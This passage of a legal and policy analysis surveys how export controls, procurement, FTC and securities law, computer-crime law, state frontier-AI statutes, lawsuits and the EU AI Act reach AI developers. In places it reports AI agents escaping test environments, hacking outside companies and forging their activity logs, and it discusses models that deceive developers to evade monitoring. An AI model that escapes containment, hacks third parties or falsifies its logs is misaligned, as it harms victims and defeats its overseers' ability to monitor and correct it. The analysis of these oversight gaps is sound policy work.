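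CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, argues that the shutdown also hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Lawfare reports that foreign users lost trust in American AI, and that Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models, which no such order could switch off.

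### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's other dispute with the government began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed some work that ordinary customers may not do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic relied entirely on the contract to enforce these limits. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

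In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two that covered lethal weapons and surveillance. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having what it called a veto over military operations. Suppliers don't normally decide how the military uses their products, but they can warn about the products' limits, and Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly such a warning. Its objection to surveillance was more a matter of principle.

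On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That restriction could have hurt Anthropic more than losing the government's business, since Amazon and Google, which sell its models through their clouds, also work for the military.

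In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
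| Bad intent required? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion in force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Some of her best evidence was the government's own conduct. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote in an email to Dario Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was using Mythos.

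The appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion from much the same history. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

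Lin's account of what appear to be the same events is much less alarming. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The comment about an operation came from one unnamed executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. But the two courts were answering somewhat different questions, since Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential saboteur for an adversary, while the appeals judges asked only whether the Secretary could reasonably worry about relying on its product.

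Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor. That criticism seems fair. Every AI developer trains its models and can influence what they refuse to do. If that is enough for the statute to apply, the statute doesn't clearly distinguish a dangerous supplier from one with inconvenient terms.

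On 18 November, the government urged the full court not to rehear the case, saying it raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive, which is a fairly small sample.

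### How a purchasing rule regulates

On 9 January 2026, before the ban, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Any developer that wants military business has to accept the term, though no agency asked for public comment and Congress did not vote on it. A company that had promised its staff or customers never to allow a particular military use would have to break that promise or give up military contracts.

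Hegseth used this kind of regulation to remove companies' restrictions, but another Defense Secretary could use it to require independent testing before the department buys a model, or a report whenever an AI agent exceeds its authority. A developer that wanted the contract would probably apply the same procedures to its commercial models, because maintaining two sets of procedures is expensive.

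The power to blacklist a supplier makes the purchasing rule much more effective. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million. A formal exclusion also makes other companies hesitate to use Claude in their military work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies may now be able to use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

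Even under the exclusion, military contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. An excluded company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. But the exclusion can take effect before the company has a chance to respond. The Pentagon skipped the notice and response that the statute normally requires, and the majority called this a harmless error because following the procedure would not have changed the Secretary's decision.

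### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth had also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security a few days before Hegseth declared it a danger.

The act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, and to answer surveys about their industry. President Biden used it to make developers report their test results. It is less clear whether the act can force a company to sell on terms it rejects. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government might have replied that it was asking for the same model Anthropic already supplied. It would be harder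 for the government to demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to do certain tasks it tends to refuse, because that would mean making a new product.

Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has answered these questions. The act is weak as a safety law because it helps the government get more of something it needs but gives it no general power to stop a company from making or selling something dangerous.

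### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads customers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It can demand documents and testimony from a company it is investigating. Under a separate power, it can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used that power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested chatbots that act as companions for children.

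On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Such investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not learn what the commission found unless it brings a case. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so companies may hesitate to report accidents candidly to the Force.

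The FTC can order a company to change its behaviour for years and seek fines if it disobeys. It can also make a company delete a model, as it did in 2021 when it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A company can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow a demand for documents, and can challenge a final order in an appeals court.

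The ban on deception could in principle make a safety framework binding. If a developer told customers that it would never release a model without certain safeguards, then secretly released one without them, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers. The FTC would need to show that the promise mattered to those customers, which might be easy if the customer is a hospital buying a model to handle patient records but hard if it is a teenager using one for homework.

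But a company can avoid this risk by promising less. When Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a plan, it reduced what the FTC could hold it to. A developer that openly describes weak safeguards might not be deceiving anyone. The FTC could still call the release unfair, but it has become cautious about that argument. In December 2025, in line with the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI, it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

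### Promises to investors

Securities law also requires companies to be honest, in this case with people who buy their shares. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose important risks, and investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can investigate and seek fines. Anthropic's prospectus has already given outsiders better information than most of its safety publications, including that the company had met its own threshold for automated research.

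Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which can be very different from what is dangerous. Suppose an Anthropic agent breaks into a small hospital's computers and causes $10 million of damage. The hospital might close, but for a company worth $2 trillion the loss would be 0.0005% of its value. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors didn't need to know, unless the accident suggested a much larger problem with its models.

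The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents has a similar gap. It requires listed companies to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, but it covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. An agent might attack someone else's computers without damaging its developer's systems. Private companies, which still include OpenAI, disclose much less than listed ones.

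### Crimes that nobody intended

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* said their acts could be "a string of white-collar felonies" if a human had done them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent because it isn't a person, and the engineers who started the test apparently did not intend an attack on Hugging Face.

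Prosecutors can charge a company for its employees' crimes, but they usually have to identify an employee with the required state of mind. Even the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punishes reckless damage requires intentional access. If an engineer tells an AI agent to break into a bank, the agent is her tool and the case is fairly simple. If she tells it to get the highest possible score on a test, and it breaks into a company to find out how the test is scored, she has probably been careless at most.

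Repeated accidents would weaken this defence. An executive who knows that agents keep escaping from a certain kind of test, and orders another without fixing the problem, may find it harder to claim she didn't expect an escape. Prosecutors might argue that she deliberately avoided learning what the agents would do, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. Still, a jury would have to find this beyond reasonable doubt, and an expert could testify that she honestly thought the new test was safe.

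A criminal investigation can produce excellent evidence, because prosecutors can use search warrants and make witnesses testify before a grand jury. But it begins after something has gone wrong, and grand jury evidence is normally secret. If Congress removed the requirement to prove intent, an engineer could go to prison for a mistake that the best experts in her field would have made.

### What Congress can find out

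In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A congressional committee can demand documents and sworn testimony on almost any subject Congress could legislate on, so it doesn't need to suspect a crime. It could ask about internal deployment, training, or why managers missed a warning.

Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees from January 2027. Senator Ed Markey suggested they would issue many subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley will be in the minority, so he will probably need Democratic help to compel anyone to answer him. It is also unclear which committee would lead an investigation. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out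 a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying to keep the subject for themselves.

A congressional committee has an advantage over evaluators like METR because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing. If a committee obtained the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, it could publish that evidence without Anthropic's consent. Publishing it might sometimes be wrong, for the reasons Anthropic gave for the redactions. Members also have reasons to prefer an embarrassing email to a complicated explanation of test results.

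If a company refuses a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold it in contempt. The chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, though the department may decline, or ask a court to order compliance, which can take months. Congress cannot use a subpoena to stop a release or fine a developer for an unsafe model. It can only pass a law or embarrass the company into changing its behaviour.

### Whether these laws are enough

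The table compares the powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials can learn | What they can do | Review for the company | What it can't easily reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An export of controlled technology, or a letter requiring a licence | Licence applications and export records | Refuse a licence, fine or prosecute | Appeal within the department; narrow court review | Use by Americans, and perhaps remote use by anyone |
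| Procurement | A purchase, or a finding of supply chain risk | What suppliers disclose and what buyers' tests find | Set contract terms or exclude a supplier | Court, sometimes only after the exclusion starts | Developers that don't need government business |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Answers to compulsory surveys | Put defence orders first | Court | Unsafe release or internal use |
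| FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair practices | Documents, testimony and special reports | Order changes or deletion of a model | The commission, then the courts | Internal use that affects no consumers |
| Securities law | Selling or listing shares | Risks important to investors | Fine the company; investors can also sue | Court | Dangers that would barely affect investors |
| Computer-crime law | Intentional unauthorised access | Evidence from warrants and grand juries | Prosecute; victims can sometimes sue | Criminal trial and appeal | Accidents nobody intended |
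| Congressional investigation | A possible subject of legislation | Documents and sworn testimony | Publish findings or hold a company in contempt | Mostly when someone enforces the subpoena | Stopping a release |

People who think these laws suffice can point out that the government used them to take a leading model off the market within hours, and that the FTC can order a company to delete a model. General laws also don't become outdated when developers find a cheaper way to train, and they let the government leave companies alone until it has some reason to act. A special regulator might spend years inspecting harmless models while the industry learned to influence it.

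The shutdown of Fable 5 gives more support to the other side. According to Sacks, the government acted on a demonstration by a company that was both an investor in Anthropic and its supplier. No official had a routine duty to inspect the model, agree on a test with Anthropic and decide by a known date. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the administration for using the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had" days after choosing voluntary review. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Even if officials acted only for security reasons, a competitor could not learn from the case how dangerous a model must be before the government intervenes.

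A regulator with a fixed procedure might be too slow in a real emergency, but Commerce could have acted first and justified the order afterwards with evidence that an independent judge or expert could examine. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write the standards if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

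The lack of inspection may matter most for models that nobody outside the company uses. Suppose a private developer trains a model that could design a dangerous virus and lets only its American researchers use it. The developer exports nothing, sells nothing to the government or consumers, has no listed shares, and does not break into computers. A committee could demand information about the model, but only after someone told it that the model existed.

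## State laws, lawsuits and European rules

California's SB 53 covers some models that federal law doesn't. Since January 2026 it has applied to anyone who trains a frontier model, even one used only inside the company. But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have to send the state their assessments of the dangers of internal use. A start-up with investor funding but no revenue would have few obligations under the law. If it trained a model that could design viruses, the state might not learn that the model existed until after a serious accident.

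### What the three laws require

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat much of SB 53 word for word. The table compares the enacted texts, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those above the $500 million threshold.

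| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
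| Risks of internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | The same, but the agency must agree to another schedule |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | No provision | Protects staff who work on serious risks |
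| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases a model. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under these laws.

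The most important duty is probably to follow the framework, because this duty lets a state enforce company policy. The laws list subjects a framework must cover, including security for the weights and the risks of internal use, but they don't set a minimum standard for any of them. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, SB 53 was already in force, but it required the company only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

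The first public dispute over this duty came the same month, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following the company's own framework. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the model's safety report was meant to clarify what the framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A company that can defend itself by pointing to ambiguity in its own rules has a reason to keep them vague.

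The duty to report on internal use has a similar weakness. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company can reduce what it has to report by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty of this kind gives companies an incentive to skip assessments unless the law also sets a minimum for them.

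The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was about $7.7 million an hour, so it takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine in roughly eight minutes. A company found to have broken the law could still lose customers, and each violation can bring a separate fine.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois bar developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They also void contracts that would stop these employees from speaking to the authorities. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a complaint, and share complaints every quarter with all directors except those accused in them.

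California's version gives employees stronger protection in court. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover her lawyers' fees, and a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees a rushed test may have to rely on a state's general whistleblower law. The protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or embedded evaluators such as METR.

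Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators had considered whistleblower protections and outside audits for the act, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version contains neither.

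Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, which might be a problem for Accenture because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

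An Illinois auditor has to assess the company's internal controls in detail and report any material departure from the law. As under the White House Accord, the auditor mostly checks the company against rules it wrote itself. But the public would at least learn from the report which promises the company had kept, which outsiders now have to guess.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state recognise private bodies that check AI models for safety. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January. Such rules could make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who favours it, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor at all.

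### An agent that escapes and hurts nobody

Suppose a developer tests how well a new agent can hack in March 2027, when all three laws will be in force. The agent escapes its closed test environment, breaks into a payroll company and copies some files. Nobody is killed or injured, and the payroll company spends $2 million on repairs. The developer must report this only if it counts as a "critical safety incident", which all three states define as the same four kinds of event.

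Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model must be reported only if they result in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights of the best American model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The payroll company's loss is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold.

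That leaves deception, which requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to it and found it unclear whether the attack met all these conditions.

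An agent that only tries every available route may not have deceived anyone. If it also forged its activity logs, as investigators found OpenAI's agents had sometimes done, the case for deception is much stronger. The exception for tests probably doesn't help the developer, because the developer was testing the agent's hacking and not its honesty. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. A prosecutor could argue that legislators feared just this kind of agent, one able to escape and hack by itself. The developer could reply that copying payroll files is far less serious than killing 50 people.

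The developer probably doesn't have to report the incident if the agent forged nothing. If the agent did forge something, a careful developer would report, though one that stayed silent would have a reasonable defence. If a report is due and the developer discovers the incident at noon on 1 March, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the agent were still outside the developer's control and somebody might die, the developer would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

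The report can be very short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and briefly describe it. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the payroll company.

The public would probably learn little, because all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a confidential channel for sending them. Officials must instead produce annual reports that combine and anonymize information about incidents. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A March 2027 incident might therefore appear in a Californian total ten months later, without naming the developer or the victim.

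### What California has done so far

California officials reached the same conclusion about the real attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An office that receives no reports can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or companies did not report them. By early December, California had not published any incident summaries, and no fines under SB 53 were publicly known.

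State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, since he was running for Congress on his record. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after critics had called the dangers hypothetical, a criticism that events have clearly weakened.

OpenAI fought SB 1047 and then asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*; Fortune, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services defended the existing reporting threshold, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That concern is fair, because trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a brief notice first and fuller details later,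 and putting less urgent events in periodic reports. They would also let officials demand records and revise the list of reportable events. New York's office can already write rules requiring more information after an incident, though it probably can't change the statute's definition.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted against OpenAI without waiting for a better reporting law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September while investigating the company's cybersecurity incidents. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than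 SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its tests and run them in secure environments. He also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The maximum total is $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents he alleges counts as a violation, but more than $42 million if each of the more than 17,000 automated actions that KQED reports in the Hugging Face attack does. A court order about testing would matter more to OpenAI than either sum, and it would be the first time an American court had told a developer how to run its research.

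Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a group of 15 states that is also seeking explanations from OpenAI, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

The Trump administration opposes these state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to attach similar language to the annual defence bill that autumn.

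On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also told Commerce to deny some federal broadband money to states with such laws, and asked other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways existing federal law might override state AI laws.

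An executive order can displace a state statute only if Congress has passed a law that gives the president or an agency that authority. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials about how to use their powers. Congress considered displacing state AI laws twice in 2025 and declined both times. California can therefore keep enforcing SB 53 until Congress acts or a court rules against the law.

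The order can still put pressure on states. A governor who needs broadband money may prefer a weaker AI law to years of litigation, even if she would eventually win. Her legal case would be fairly good, because Congress sets the conditions on federal money, and states must be able to know those conditions when they accept it. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to connect homes to the internet.

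Illinois legislators passed SB 315 despite the pressure, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The Justice Department's best-known case concerns a law Colorado passed in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the department intervened on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unequal outcomes between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May 2026. The equal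 protection argument would be little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rely on free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the law probably forced the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that writing about catastrophic risk is equally controversial. California could answer that a company's test results and security practices are facts about its product, of the kind governments have long required companies to disclose.

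Companies also complain about having to obey many different state laws, but the complaint is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general because the three share so much text. A developer could send nearly the same incident report to all three states. California and New York may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would go further and accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law required similar audits.

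SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to disclose certain tests, the company could have an excuse for not publishing them in California.

### What victims can sue for

The payroll company could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss. The company never accepted the developer's terms of service, so it isn't bound by the clauses that would require a customer to arbitrate and limit the damages a customer could recover.

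The developer's published framework might be the payroll company's best evidence. If the framework promised constant monitoring of dangerous tests and nobody was watching, a jury could reasonably call that careless. A developer could reduce this risk by promising less, as it could under the FTC's ban on deception. The voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 could also serve as evidence, because a court can consider what careful companies normally do. The New York and Illinois acts don't let private parties sue for breaches of the acts, but all three laws leave other legal claims intact.

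Even a careless developer doesn't have to pay for every loss it causes. If the payroll company had to stop work for a week, thousands of people might get their wages late and some shops might lose sales. Courts often refuse to compensate people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, because the claims might never end. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

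Product liability can be easier for victims to establish, because they may need to prove only that the product was defective, not that the company was careless. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed. The mother of a boy who had killed himself brought the case. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Product liability would be hard to apply to the payroll company's case because the developer was still testing the agent and had not sold it.

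Causation is a bigger obstacle when a person misuses a model. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10% chance of making a working biological weapon without a certain model and a 15% chance with it. If the group uses the model and succeeds, there is only a one-in-three chance that it would have failed without the model (5 ÷ 15). A victim normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused her injury, so she could lose even though the model had raised the risk by half. The developer would also blame the terrorists and argue that other models or textbooks could have given the same help. New York's act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

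The victim would also struggle to prove what happened inside the company, but a lawsuit can uncover more of this than most other oversight arrangements can. Once a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a federal court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

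Evidence that a plaintiff obtains may never become public. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, and a company can settle before trial to keep a damaging document from coming out. Customers may never reach court, because a user bound by OpenAI's consumer terms usually has to arbitrate in private. A suit by a state attorney general, such as California's Rob Bonta, is more likely to make evidence public, since he isn't bound by those terms and can refuse to settle in secret.

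Ordinary liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring legislators to predict each accident. It works best for moderate harms that a victim can trace to a company and the company can pay for. It is a poor deterrent to catastrophes because the damages could exceed the company's assets, which are the most it can lose.

### Suing companies for slowing down

Bonta accuses OpenAI of moving too fast. The plaintiffs in the "pacing" suits that Crowell & Moring mentioned instead allege that AI companies agreed to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could violate the act, since customers would get less for their money.

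The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Each company may decide on its own to delay a model, even if it expects its competitors to do the same, and courts dismiss cases that allege only similar behaviour. Amodei's September essay and Altman's public reply look more like evidence of an agreement than most such behaviour, because two competitors openly discussed their pace and promised to match each other on outside evaluators. But they didn't publicly agree on a release date or a limit on training. A private message proposing either would be far more damaging.

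Safety may be a poor defence to an antitrust claim if there was an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by a professional society of engineers, which had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would have a better case for a shared testing standard that left each free to release a model as soon as it passed. They may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everybody down, because antitrust law generally exempts lobbying.

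Customers would also have to prove their losses, and nobody knows exactly what an unreleased model would have been worth to them. If they succeeded, the damages would be tripled, so a delay that cost ten million subscribers $20 each would result in $600 million in damages. Many subscribers have waived class actions in their contracts, so such a case might depend on businesses whose contracts have different terms.

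These suits could discourage useful cooperation even if they fail. Cautious lawyers might tell their companies not to discuss safety delays with competitors at all, so each company would have to decide whether to slow down without knowing the others' plans.

### What Europe can demand

The European Union's AI Act binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models presumed to pose "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

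The Commission has powers that no American agency holds over frontier models as such. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's limit for a single violation.

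Many American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. That provision would fit the payroll break-in better than anything in the American state laws. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it didn't cover an agent still in testing.

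Americans benefit from some of the European rules. They can read the training data summaries that developers must publish, and a safeguard built to comply with the rules may also protect American users if the developer doesn't want to maintain two versions. But a developer can avoid the rules by selling a model only in the United States.

The incident reports are confidential, so an American company hacked by an AI agent couldn't get them just by asking the Commission. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the act allows the Commission and European governments to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Without such an agreement, officials in Brussels could know more about an accident at a San Francisco company than officials in Sacramento or Washington do.

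## What the bills in Congress would change

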